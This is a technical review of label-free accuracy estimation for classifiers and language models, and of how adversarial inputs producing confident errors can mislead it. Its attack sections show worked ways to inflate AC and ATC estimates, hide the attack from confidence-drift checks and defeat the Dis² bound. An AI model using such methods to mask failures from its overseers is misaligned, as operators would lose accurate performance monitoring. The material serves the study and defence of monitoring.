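# Adversarial inputs that cause confident errors and mislead accuracy estimates made without labels

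## How accuracy is estimated without labels, and how it could be misled

Label-free accuracy estimation means predicting how often a machine-learning model is right on new data without having the correct answers. Normally, people measure accuracy by labeling a sample of inputs and checking how often the model's answers match the labels. Once a model is in use, however, labels often arrive late or never, and paying experts to write them is expensive. Many label-free methods instead use the model's confidence, a number for each answer that indicates how likely it is to be right. These methods work as long as confidence falls when accuracy falls. Confident errors, which are wrong answers with confidence as high as that of typical right answers, lower accuracy without lowering confidence. Someone who can choose the inputs may be able to cause such errors on purpose.

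*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual setting, in which the operator has a fixed model, some labelled data that was not used in training (the source data), and unlabelled data from deployment (the target data). For example, a company might have labelled 2,000 customer questions before launch and now receive thousands of unlabelled ones a day. Accuracy on the 2,000 reliably predicts accuracy on the new questions only while the new questions resemble the old. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate the new accuracy correctly under every kind of change, so each method relies on some assumption about what has changed.

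### Three sources of confidence

Measuring confidence takes the least extra computation when it uses the probabilities that the model already produces. An image classifier outputs one probability per class, and the largest can serve as the confidence. The entropy of the whole list, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, can also be used. It is low when one class takes nearly all the probability and high when several share it. A language model computes such a list for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes, so the operator has to combine many lists into one number, for instance by averaging the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer.

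A slower method is repeated sampling, in which the operator asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the answers agree. The operator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works even when the provider hides the token probabilities.

None of these methods needs labelled training data, and *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) argues for them for that reason. It compares average token log-probability with estimators trained on labelled questions. Log-probability does about as well or better on familiar questions, and much better when the questions change, because the trained estimators have learned which regions of the question space are easy. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) adds another group of methods, which use a model's internal signals. One example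 is a classifier trained on the vectors inside the network.

Different sources of confidence can give different scores for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed across five open language models and four question sets. They changed only how they measured each score, for example the text that came before the answer when they read off its token probability. Changing that text moved the gap in calibration error between stated and token confidence by 0.287, compared with a gap of 0.304. The experiment involved no attack, but it suggests that surrounding text can change token confidence substantially even when the answer stays the same. In many deployments, the user writes much of that text.

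### Calibration and ranking

Confidence can be good in two senses. A model is calibrated if, among all the answers with confidence $s$, a share $s$ is right: of the answers at 80%, four in five are correct. Researchers usually measure departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy $A_m$ and mean confidence $C_m$ in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_m$:

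$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert A_m-C_m\rvert .$$

The other sense is ranking, usually measured by the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and below 0.5 wrong answers tend to have higher confidence.

High accuracy does not guarantee good calibration or good ranking, and neither of those guarantees the other. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 frontier language models to state their confidence and scored their responses with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random with calibrated confidence.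 *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to give better confidence estimates before and after reasoning, reports signs of a trade-off between calibration and ranking on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Accuracy on SimpleQA was only about 5%, so these results are based on few correct answers.

### Average Confidence, Difference of Confidences and thresholds

Let $a_S$ and $a_T$ be the accuracy on source and target data, and let $\bar s_S$ and $\bar s_T$ be the mean confidence on each. The operator knows all of these except $a_T$.

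Average Confidence (AC) uses $\bar s_T$ as its accuracy estimate, so its error is $\bar s_T-a_T$, the model's overconfidence on the target data. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024) show in *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that the estimate is unbiased if the model is calibrated on the target data, but the operator cannot check this without labels.

The link to ECE takes one line. Drop the absolute-value bars from the formula above, reverse the sign, and the weighted gaps add up to mean confidence minus accuracy, which is AC's error. Putting the bars back can only make the sum larger, so

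$$\lvert \bar s_T-a_T\rvert \le \mathrm{ECE},$$

with equality when every bin errs in the same direction. Suppose half the answers have confidence 0.9, half have 0.5, and both halves are right 70% of the time. The ECE is 0.2, yet AC reports exactly 70%, because overconfidence in one bin cancels underconfidence in the other.

Kivimäki and colleagues observed this cancellation when they trained seven standard classifiers on synthetic data and then raised the share of hard examples. For naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, the calibration error before any shift was 21.4% in their harder scenario, yet AC missed the accuracy by only 2.1 points. After the strongest shift, the calibration error was 36.6% and AC missed by 27.2 points. Once they had recalibrated the models on source data, the correlation between calibration error and AC's error was 0.98 in one scenario and 0.99 in the other.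 To mislead AC, an attacker therefore needs calibration errors that are large and mostly in the same direction.

Difference of Confidences (DoC) tries to correct for a model that was already miscalibrated on the source data. In its simplest form it starts from the known source accuracy and subtracts the fall in mean confidence:

$$\mathrm{DoC}=a_S-(\bar s_S-\bar s_T).$$

Subtracting $a_T$ from the DoC estimate and rearranging shows that its error is the overconfidence on target data minus the overconfidence on source data. If a model is 10 points overconfident on both, AC overestimates accuracy by 10 points and DoC has no error. DoC beats AC whenever source and target overconfidence have the same sign and the source value is less than twice the target value in magnitude. This condition is weaker than the one Kivimäki and colleagues give, which requires miscalibration to grow in the same direction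 after the shift. For example, if overconfidence shrinks from 10 points to 8, AC is off by 8 and DoC by 2. DoC offers no protection against overconfidence that appears only on the new inputs, which is what an attacker would be trying to create.

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, counts the answers above a confidence threshold instead of averaging confidence. The operator chooses a threshold $t$ so that the share of answers on the source data with confidence below $t$ equals the error rate. If the model got 20% of the source questions wrong, 20% of its answers to them fall below $t$. The accuracy estimate for the target data is then the share of answers above $t$. The confidence score can be the largest probability or the negative entropy.

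ATC counts wrong answers above the threshold $t$ as right and right answers below it as wrong. The error in its accuracy estimate is the share of answers in the first group minus the share in the second. ATC sets $t$ so that these shares are equal on source data. To inflate the estimate, an attacker needs wrong answers with confidence above $t$, and confidence barely above $t$ works as well as 99%, whereas with AC each extra point of confidence raises the estimate further.

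How well the three methods perform without an attacker depends heavily on the data. The table gives their mean absolute errors in percentage points, all after calibration on source data.

| Test | AC | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues: ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Garg and colleagues: object classes with unfamiliar subtypes (Nonliving-26) | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |
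| Kivimäki and colleagues: synthetic data, linear boundary | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Kivimäki and colleagues: synthetic data, curved boundary | 4.2 | 4.3 | 12.6 |

ATC is far ahead on images but behind on the synthetic data, where Kivimäki and colleagues drew batches of 500, closer to what a monitoring system receives in one window. On the unfamiliar subtypes, all three methods miss by 18 points or more, even though the shift is an ordinary one and nobody is trying to fool them. Absolute errors also don't show whether an estimate is too high or too low, and an operator who fears a hidden drop in accuracy cares mostly about estimates that are too high.

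### Two estimators for language models

Tasks for language models differ in format as well as difficulty, so a confidence threshold set on one task may not work on another. Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, trained a small second model, the meta-model, to predict accuracy from confidence. For each dataset, they computed the language model's confidence on every question, sorted the values and kept a fixed number of percentiles, which they call a confidence profile. The meta-model learned to map profiles to accuracy on datasets with labels, and then predicted accuracy on datasets it had not seen.

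They tested four language models (OPT and LLaMA, with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters) on three collections of question-answering tasks, for a total of 12 settings and 91 datasets. The best version of the meta-model beat every baseline in 8 of the 12 settings, and in those eight its error averaged about 24% lower than the best baseline's. Averaged over all settings, its estimate was about as accurate as one made from 40 labelled examples per task. On multiple-choice questions, its estimate was off by 2.5 points with OPT-13B and by 11 points with LLaMA-13B, where AC was off by 8.6.

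Some of the comparisons provide little evidence about confidence. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with four options, both OPT models scored about 27%, barely better than guessing. The best estimates there came from a baseline that ignores the new data and reports the average accuracy on the old data. ATC's estimates were off by 20 to 38 points throughout. Fu and colleagues left out models above 13 billion parameters and models tuned to follow instructions. They note that such tuning might badly hurt calibration, so the results may not hold for the assistants that companies deploy now.

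*Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) estimates accuracy from the entropy at each token of an answer, computed over the 20 most probable candidates, which many commercial interfaces expose. It summarises the resulting curve in up to 17 statistics, such as its maximum, spread, percentiles and sum, and a small classifier turns these into a probability that the answer is right. The accuracy estimate is the average of those probabilities over a batch, as in AC, but with a learned confidence in place of the raw one.

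The main test covers nine open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten benchmarks in mathematics and science. Training on two benchmarks, one of school arithmetic and one of olympiad problems, produced mean errors of 3 points (Phi-3.5-Mini) to 15 points (GPT-OSS 20B) on the other eight. The choice of training data mattered much more than the choice of classifier. Depending on the model, the median error was 20 to 27 points with one training benchmark and 6 to 16 points with four.

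ATC did well in *Entropy Sentinel*, unlike in the tests by Fu and colleagues. With the maximum entropy as its score, its median error was 8 points, compared with 13 for the standard version of the classifier. A likely reason for the contrast is that Fu and colleagues fitted a threshold on one dataset at a time and averaged the resulting estimates, across tasks of many kinds, whereas all ten benchmarks in *Entropy Sentinel* require worked solutions to technical problems.

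Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also tried open-ended requests from real users, with GPT-5.4-Mini judging quality. For four of the nine models, the estimates closely followed the judge's scores across categories (correlations of 0.79 to 0.91). For the other five, the link was weak or absent, and the researchers cannot explain which models will show it. They add that changing the prompt wording or answer format can shift entropy without changing ability, and advise retraining the classifier whenever the serving set-up changes. An attacker would look for a deliberate way to cause such a shift, but neither paper tests inputs chosen to mislead the estimate.

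### Dataset accuracy and single errors

An operator may use the same confidence scores to estimate the accuracy of a whole batch or to decide which answers in it to distrust, but scores that work well for one purpose can fail at the other. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, average confidence (AC) matches its accuracy exactly, but the AUROC is 0.5 because the scores can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The reverse happens with a model that is right half the time and has confidence 0.99 on every right answer and 0.95 on every wrong one. Its scores separate the two perfectly, for an AUROC of 1, but AC estimates its accuracy at 97%.

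Measurements also show that detecting single wrong answers and estimating accuracy over a batch are only weakly related. In the main configurations of *Entropy Sentinel*, AUROC on single answers explained less than a tenth of the variation in batch-level error. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro suggest that the entropy statistics are noisy but roughly calibrated, so the noise averages out over a batch. Much of the literature on attacks reports a fall in AUROC or a rise in confidence on single wrong answers, which shows that a method for flagging wrong answers has failed. Whether an accuracy estimate would also have failed depends on mean confidence and accuracy over the whole batch, or on the count of answers above a threshold.

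### What an attacker would need

The attacker chooses inputs but does not change the model or the estimator. The attacker could be one user with many accounts, a group that sends a service many prepared questions, or someone who plants altered images where the model will collect them.

How much damage this does to an estimate for the whole stream depends first on the share of inputs under the attacker's control. Call the share $\alpha$. AC's error is then an average:

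$$(1-\alpha)\times(\text{overconfidence on ordinary inputs})+\alpha\times(\text{overconfidence on crafted inputs}).$$

Suppose AC is exact on ordinary traffic, where the model is right 80% of the time, and 5% of the stream consists of crafted inputs that the model always gets wrong at 95% confidence. True accuracy drops to 76%, but AC reports 80.75%, so the estimate is 4.75 points too high and the operator sees a slight improvement. An attacker who controls a share $\alpha$ of the stream can add at most $\alpha$ to the error in this way. The same limit holds for ATC and *Entropy Sentinel*, which also average over single answers. It does not hold for the meta-model of Fu and colleagues, where a small change in the confidence profile could in principle produce a large change in the output. If the operator tracks accuracy by category, the error within one category can also be much larger. For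 example, if all the crafted inputs fall in a category that makes up a tenth of the traffic, they are half of that category, and the limit there is 50 points.

An attacker can craft such inputs more easily the more they know about the model. An attacker who has the weights (a white-box attack) can compute which change to an input raises the confidence of a wrong answer fastest. One who sees only outputs (a black-box attack) has to search by trial and error, or craft inputs on a similar model and hope that they also work on the target. Knowing how the estimator works helps too. Against ATC, an attacker who knows the threshold can stop as soon as a wrong answer's score passes it. Against an estimator that samples repeatedly, the attacker has to make the model give the same wrong answer each time.

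Attacks also differ in their aim. An overconfidence attack raises confidence without making the answers more accurate, so a failing model looks better than it is and stays in service. An underconfidence attack lowers confidence so that a working model looks broken, and the operator might withdraw it or send thousands of good answers to human reviewers. Many attacks on accuracy fit neither category. If crafted inputs cut both accuracy and average confidence (AC) from 90% to 30%, AC is still a correct estimate of accuracy. A high success rate in causing errors is therefore not evidence that the estimate was wrong.

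Confident errors can also accumulate without an attacker, through the selection of questions. An adversarial question set consists of questions that someone wrote or kept because some model, or people, answered them wrongly. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence each and gets 900 right, so it is perfectly calibrated on them. If someone then makes a new set from the 100 it missed, AC still estimates 90% accuracy, but the actual accuracy is zero. This happens without anyone changing the questions or looking at the confidence scores. Kivimäki and colleagues advise operators to monitor inputs as well as confidence, in case new data come from regions unfamiliar to the model. That would catch unusual inputs, but these 100 questions came from the same pool as the other 900 and may look no different. A second model's accuracy on the 100 questions depends on how many of the first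 model's mistakes it shares.

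## What theory can and cannot guarantee

Every label-free estimate depends on an assumption about how the correct labels for the new (target) inputs relate to those for the old (source) inputs. Garg and colleagues asked how much that assumption must determine. They imagined an operator who knows the exact joint distribution of source inputs and labels, $p_s(x,y)$, and the exact distribution of target inputs, $p_t(x)$, which is more than any real operator knows. The operator lacks only $p_t(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given a target input.

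By their Proposition 1, this knowledge determines the target accuracy of every classifier if and only if the assumptions leave just one possible $p_t(y\mid x)$. If only one is possible, the operator can compute the accuracy from it and the inputs. Now suppose that two distributions remain possible in a problem with classes 0 and 1, and that they differ on some inputs that occur in the target data. Take a classifier that answers 0 wherever the first distribution makes class 1 more likely than the second does, and 1 wherever the first makes class 1 less likely. Its error rate is higher under the first distribution than under the second, but the operator has the same information in both cases, so that information cannot determine the classifier's accuracy.

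The proof uses a classifier chosen to suit the two labellings, so its result might not apply to a particular deployed model. Two labellings can differ on many inputs and still give that model the same accuracy. But the operator would have to know that the differences cancel, which is another assumption about labels. An attacker works in the opposite order from the proof, starting with a fixed model and looking for inputs it gets wrong.

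It follows (Corollary 1) that no single method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. Suppose a clinic's model diagnoses an illness from a cough alone, calling every patient with a cough ill and the rest healthy. In the source data, half the patients are ill, 90% of the ill cough, and 40% of the healthy cough, so the model is right 75% of the time. Then the share of patients with a cough rises from 65% to 80%. Two different shifts could explain this rise, and the unlabelled data would be the same under both. Under label shift, the illness may have spread from 50% to 80% of patients, while the ill and the healthy each cough as often as before. The model's accuracy then rises to 84%. Under covariate shift, more people may cough for some other reason, while patients with and without a cough are each as likely to be ill as before. Accuracy then falls to 73%.

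Garg and colleagues make the same point with two overlapping normal distributions. They claim that the two kinds of shift give different errors for every classifier, but the last line of their derivation has a sign error. If the classes are equally common in the source data, a boundary midway between the two means has the same error under both shifts. The corollary still holds because it requires only one classifier for which the errors differ.

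### Covariate shift, and inputs unlike the source data

If the operator knows that only the mix of inputs has changed, accuracy is recoverable. Under covariate shift the labels given the inputs stay as they were, $p_t(y\mid x)=p_s(y\mid x)$, and every kind of target input also occurs in the source data. The operator can then reweight the labelled source examples to match the new mix:

$$\text{target error}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_s}\!\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\mathbf 1\{f(x)\neq y\}\right].$$

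Here $f$ is the model, and the indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose half the source questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right. If 80% of the new questions are hard, accuracy on them is $0.2\times 90\%+0.8\times 60\%=66\%$. The calculation doesn't use the model's confidence, so confident errors can't distort the estimate.

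The formula does not work for inputs outside the support of the source data, meaning inputs of a kind that never occurs there. For these inputs $p_s(x)$ is zero, so the weight is undefined and the operator has no labelled cases to reweight. If 30% of the new questions are like this, the model's accuracy on them could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall accuracy is uncertain by 30 percentage points.

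Crafted inputs usually break this second condition but not the first, because the attacker doesn't have to change the relation between inputs and labels. A photograph of a dog with slightly altered pixels still shows a dog, so the correct label is the same, but photographs with that particular pattern of alterations almost never occur in the source data.

Support is also hard to apply to real data, because two photographs or two long questions are almost never identical, so operators have to group inputs before they can compare frequencies. Garg and colleagues show that grouping does no harm if the groups retain everything relevant to the label, but confidence bands don't retain that much. Using them assumes that answers at 90% confidence, for example, are right as often as they used to be, and confident errors violate that assumption. Reweighting by ten confidence bands estimated accuracy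 poorly even without an attacker. After calibration, its estimates were off by 6.5 points on average on natural shifts of ImageNet and by 31.5 points on the unfamiliar subtypes of Nonliving-26, slightly worse than AC in both cases.

### Equal confidences, different accuracies

Proposition 1 allows the operator to know the inputs exactly. AC and ATC use far less than that, only the list of confidences, and a simple argument limits every estimator of this kind. Take two datasets with identical confidences, on which the model's accuracy is $a$ and $b$. The estimator has the same data to work with in both cases and returns the same number $v$. Since the distances from $v$ to $a$ and from $v$ to $b$ add up to at least $\lvert a-b\rvert$,

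$$\max\bigl(\lvert v-a\rvert,\lvert v-b\rvert\bigr)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\lvert a-b\rvert .$$

A better formula or a larger sample doesn't help. Extra signals, such as token entropies or agreement between repeated samples, help only if they differ between the two datasets, so an attacker has to match these signals too if the estimator uses them. In the clinic example, even the inputs match, so any estimate is off by at least 5.7 points in one of the two cases.

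An example shows how little the attacker needs. A model answers 1,000 questions of the same kind as the source data. It gets 800 right, and 800 of its answers (not necessarily the same ones) are above ATC's threshold, so ATC's estimate is exact. If the answers above the threshold have confidence 0.9 and the rest have 0.4, mean confidence is 0.8, so AC is also exact. An attacker then replaces a random 200 of the questions with ones the model gets wrong. On average, this removes 160 right answers and 160 answers above the threshold.

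| Case | True accuracy | AC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 questions | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 200 replaced by wrong answers, all above the threshold | 64% | 82% | 84% |
| 200 replaced by wrong answers, 160 of them above the threshold | 64% | 80% | 80% |
| No answer changed, every confidence raised to 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 100% |

When all 200 replacements lie above the threshold, ATC counts 640 of the old answers and 200 new ones, so its estimate rises by four points while accuracy falls by 16. This 20-point error is the largest that an attacker who controls a fifth of the stream can cause.

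The case with 160 replacements above the threshold is more worrying in practice, because the attacker doesn't need to make the wrong answers more confident than the model's answers generally are. The list of 1,000 confidences is the same as before the attack, so an operator who watches for changes in the distribution of confidence sees none. By the inequality above, every estimator that uses only confidences is off by at least 8 points on either the original questions or the altered ones. AC and ATC are exact on the original questions, so they are off by the full 16 points on the altered ones.

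In the last case, the model's accuracy is unchanged and only the estimates are wrong. AC overestimates accuracy by less than ATC does because the confidences never exceed 0.9.

ATC can also fail when every input is ordinary and covariate shift holds exactly. Garg and colleagues study a toy problem in which a classifier relies on two cues, one reliable and one that only tends to accompany the right answer. They prove that ATC stays accurate however often the second cue misleads in the target data, provided nothing else changes. Suppose the reliable cue's strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a misleading second cue subtracts 0.4. The classifier is right if the total is positive, and its confidence grows with the total's absolute value. Among the misled cases, the 40% with strength below 0.4 are errors. ATC sets its threshold at an absolute value of 0.2, because strengths from 0.2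 to 0.6 also make up 40% of these cases.

If we remove every case with strength above 0.5, 80% of the remaining misled cases are errors, but only the 60% with strengths from 0.2 to 0.5 fall below the threshold. ATC therefore estimates accuracy on these misled cases at 40%, when it is actually 20%. Garg and colleagues report that ATC also overestimates accuracy when they shrink the range of the reliable cue. Reweighting would give the right answer here, since every remaining input also occurs in the source data. An attacker could produce this shift just by withholding the easy inputs.

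### Dis²: an error bound from a critic

No estimate can be right under every shift, so an operator might prefer a cautious upper bound on the error to a best guess. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) derive such a bound in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. Their method, Dis², needs only unlabelled target data and one assumption.

Write $e_T(h,h')$ for the share of target inputs on which two classifiers $h$ and $h'$ give different answers, and $e_S(h,h')$ for the same share on source inputs. The disagreement discrepancy is the difference between the two:

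$$\Delta(h,h')=e_T(h,h')-e_S(h,h').$$

The true labelling, $y^*$, is itself a rule that assigns a label to each input, so it can take the place of $h'$. The model's disagreement with $y^*$ is its error rate. This gives an identity for the target error,

$$e_T(h,y^*)=e_S(h,y^*)+\Delta(h,y^*).$$

The operator can measure the first term on the right, the source error, but the second depends on the missing labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace the second term with something measurable by training another classifier, the critic, to give the same answers as the model on source data and different answers on target data. If the critic succeeds at both, it is a rule that fits the model's behaviour on the source data and, if it gave the true labels, would make the model badly wrong on the target data. If training can't produce such a critic, large errors look less plausible.

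The step from the critic to a bound is their Assumption 3.5, that the trained critic $h'$ has at least as large a discrepancy as the truth:

$$\Delta(h,y^*)\le\Delta(h,h').$$

Substituting this into the identity gives a target error of at most $e_S(h,y^*)+\Delta(h,h')$. The operator measures these quantities on finite samples, $n_S$ labelled source inputs and $n_T$ unlabelled target inputs held out from the critic's training, and a standard inequality for averages (Hoeffding's) covers the sampling error. The result is Theorem 3.6. Under the assumption, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

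$$e_T(h,y^*)\;\le\;\hat e_S(h,y^*)+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}},$$

where hats mark values measured on the samples. Suppose the model has 10% error on the source data, and the critic disagrees with it on 5% of source inputs and 40% of target inputs. The discrepancy is 35 points. With 2,000 inputs of each kind and $\delta=0.01$, the square root adds 7.6 points, so the error is at most 52.6% and the accuracy at least 47.4%. With only 68 target inputs, as in some of Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, the square root alone adds about 20 points.

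The critic is a linear classifier that takes as input either the network's features (the numbers in its last hidden layer) or its logits (the raw score for each class). There are many more features than logits, so a critic trained on features has more ways to disagree with the model, which makes the bound looser. Rosenfeld and Garg devised a new training loss because the losses in earlier work could become small while the critic still mostly agreed with the model. They train critics from several starting points and with several settings, then keep the one with the largest discrepancy, which makes the bound more conservative.

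They compared the bound with AC, ATC and other estimators on 11 image collections, including photographs of objects, satellite images and tissue scans. Coverage is the share of shifts on which the true error did not exceed the predicted error. The table shows models trained with domain-adversarial methods separately. These methods use unlabelled target images to learn features that look alike on source and target data.

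| Method | Coverage, other training | Mean absolute error, other training | Coverage, domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.12 | 10.6 points | 0.02 |
| ATC | 0.30 | 6.7 points | 0.18 |
| Dis² on features | 1.00 | 28.1 points | 1.00 |
| Dis² on logits | 0.99 | 15.0 points | 0.75 |
| Dis² on logits, without the sampling term | 0.76 | 8.3 points | 0.42 |

An estimator that erred equally often in both directions would have coverage of about 0.5. ATC's coverage of 0.30 means that it overestimated accuracy in 70% of the shifts, by 8.4 points on average, even though nobody was trying to deceive it. The overestimates also grew as accuracy fell. Dis² on logits almost never overestimated accuracy, but its bound was typically 15 points from the true accuracy. Some of its coverage comes from the sampling term, as the last row shows.

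A fixed safety margin can also raise coverage. Rosenfeld and Garg lowered ATC's accuracy estimates by an amount learned from all the image collections but one, then tested on the one left out. This gave a coverage of 0.94 and a mean error of 15 points, the same mean error as Dis² on logits. But the remaining failures averaged almost 9 points, compared with 0.1 for Dis². There is also no reason to expect a margin learned from past shifts to protect against an attacker, who can aim for a larger error than any of those shifts caused.

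### Why the argument for Dis² lapses under attack

Rosenfeld and Garg's Theorem 3.6 depends almost entirely on Assumption 3.5. They point out that the assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error. Whether to trust the bound therefore depends on whether the assumption is believable, and they offer an argument and some evidence for it.

The argument is that the true labelling is never the worst case. The correct labels do not depend on the model, whereas the critic is trained to find a rule that makes the model fail. The true labels are therefore unlikely to give the model a higher error than the critic's rule does, provided linear critics are flexible enough. Research on transfer between datasets suggests that they are, since a linear classifier on a network's existing features can often do well after a shift. Rosenfeld and Garg illustrate the argument with circles and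 squares that a straight line separates. A convoluted true boundary could reverse every label in the target data, but a simple boundary that causes fewer errors is more plausible.

They checked the assumption afterward using the target labels. Among shifts with at least 500 target images and without domain-adversarial training, they established that it held in 56% of cases for critics on features and 26% for critics on logits, allowing a one-in-a-million chance of error. In the remaining cases, the sampling error is too large to tell whether it held. The check compares the bound with the measured target error, so an operator without labels can't run it.

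The argument requires, as Rosenfeld and Garg state explicitly, that both the target inputs and the labelling were chosen without regard to the model. An attacker who picks the target inputs after studying the model can make $\Delta(h,y^*)$ as large as possible without changing the labelling. Rosenfeld and Garg remark that a truly worst-case labelling would produce an accuracy of exactly 0%, which they say doesn't happen in practice. However, a model's accuracy is exactly 0% on a question set built only from its own mistakes.

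To defeat Dis², an attacker must make the model fail without making the critic disagree with it, because that disagreement raises the bound along with the error. Crude attacks could well fail for this reason. If the crafted inputs have features far from any in the source data, a linear critic can disagree with the model on them while still agreeing with it on the source data. The attacker therefore has to find misclassified inputs whose features resemble those of source inputs. In the extreme case, the crafted and source inputs have exactly the same feature distribution. Every critic then disagrees with the model equally often on both, so the discrepancy is zero. With 10% source error and the sample sizes used above, Dis² would put the error at no more than 17.6% even if the model misclassified every crafted input.

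Domain-adversarial training creates a mild form of this problem without any attacker. It penalises features from which a classifier can tell source from target. A critic with discrepancy $\Delta$ yields such a classifier, which guesses "target" where critic and model disagree and "source" where they agree. If source and target inputs are equally common, the guess is right with probability $(1+\Delta)/2$. Training that pushes this probability towards one half also pushes the discrepancy towards zero, whether or not the model's answers are right. With critics on the logits, coverage fell from 0.99 to 0.75, and where the bound failed, it overestimated accuracy by 5.3 points on average. Bounds from critics on the full features still held on every shift, so this looser version has some slack. Domain-adversarial training doesn't look for errors, but an attacker can search for inputs that the model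 gets wrong and whose features resemble those of source inputs.

### Guarantees from refusing to answer

A bound can hold for arbitrary inputs if the model is allowed to decline some of them. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues prove this in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) for an attacker with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the model, the training data and the algorithm. The learner first trains a classifier $h$ on $n$ labelled examples. The attacker then receives $n$ fresh ordinary examples and may replace any number of them with any inputs. The learner uses the resulting unlabelled set to decide which inputs to accept.

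Their algorithm, Rejectron, also uses critics. It searches the class of classifiers $h$ came from for one that agrees with $h$ on all the training data but disagrees with it on still-accepted inputs that make up more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test set. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two differ and searches again, stopping when no such classifier exists. Each round rejects more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test set, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds.

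Rejectron's guarantee assumes that the true labelling belongs to the class and that the training labels contain no mistakes. Since $h$ fits those labels perfectly, the true labelling agrees with $h$ on all the training data. If $h$ were wrong on accepted inputs making up more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, the true labelling would itself qualify as a critic and the algorithm would not have stopped. This argument holds whatever test inputs an attacker chooses. Dis², by contrast, assumes that the trained critic's disagreement with $h$ rises from training to test data by at least as much as the true labelling's does, and an attacker can make that assumption fail.

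The same reasoning gives a label-free accuracy bound for the unrestricted model, though Goldwasser and colleagues don't present it as one. Every error of $h$ on the batch is either among the accepted inputs, where errors make up at most a share $\epsilon$ of the batch, or among the rejected ones, which the operator can count. If the rejected share is $r$, then

$$\text{accuracy of } h \text{ on the whole batch}\;\ge\;1-r-\epsilon .$$

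With 10% rejected and $\epsilon=2\%$, accuracy is at least 88%, whoever chose the inputs and however confident the model was.

The price appears first in the number of rejections. The attacker can force the learner to reject as many inputs as the attacker has replaced, and if that is the whole batch, the bound falls to zero. What Goldwasser and colleagues do limit is the rejection of ordinary examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, both the errors and the share of the fresh ordinary examples that the learner would reject are at most

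$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta ,$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For $d=10$ and 10,000 examples the formula gives about 17%, and reaching 2% takes roughly a million. For a large neural network, whose VC dimension can run to millions or more, it gives no useful number. A cleverer algorithm could improve this only slightly, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes the sum of errors and rejections must be at least proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$. Without a shift, the corresponding rate is the much smaller $d/n$.

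Noise weakens the guarantee. If even the best classifier in the class has error $\eta$ on both the source and the target data, no learner can guarantee that both the error rate and the rejection rate on ordinary data stay below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. For example, if $\eta$ is 2%, this bound is 5%. The guarantee also doesn't apply if the correct labels change over time, as they might when a law changes the definition of forbidden content.

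A small experiment on handwritten letters shows why the learner has to examine the test inputs as a group. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters. For each letter, they took one image that the classifier misread and made 3,000 copies, each with a single pixel changed by at most 4 levels out of 256. These copies made up half of the test set. SelectiveNet, a network that decides separately whether to reject each input, rejected 24% of this test set and had an error rate of 77%. On a test set that mixed lower-case letters with capitals, it rejected 46% and had an error rate of 0.8%.

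A simplified version of the paper's method trains a classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs and rejects the test inputs that are easiest to distinguish. With a suitable threshold, it had low error and rejected few ordinary letters. Each copy looks like an ordinary letter, and only the cluster of thousands of near-identical images is suspicious. AC and ATC treat every answer separately, so they would also miss the cluster.

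Later work kept the idea of abstaining. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) presents a statistical test of whether a shift is harmful, motivated mainly by Rejectron. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that its algorithms are not robust to small perturbations but may at least abstain on the altered inputs instead of misclassifying them.

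### Testing the whole batch before accepting it

In another approach, the learner accepts or rejects the target data as a whole. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, require two properties of such a learner. Soundness means that if the learner accepts, the classifier it returns has target error at most $\epsilon$, with high probability. Completeness means that if the target inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts, with high probability. Their only assumption about the target inputs is that these are independent draws from some distribution, which an attacker may choose.

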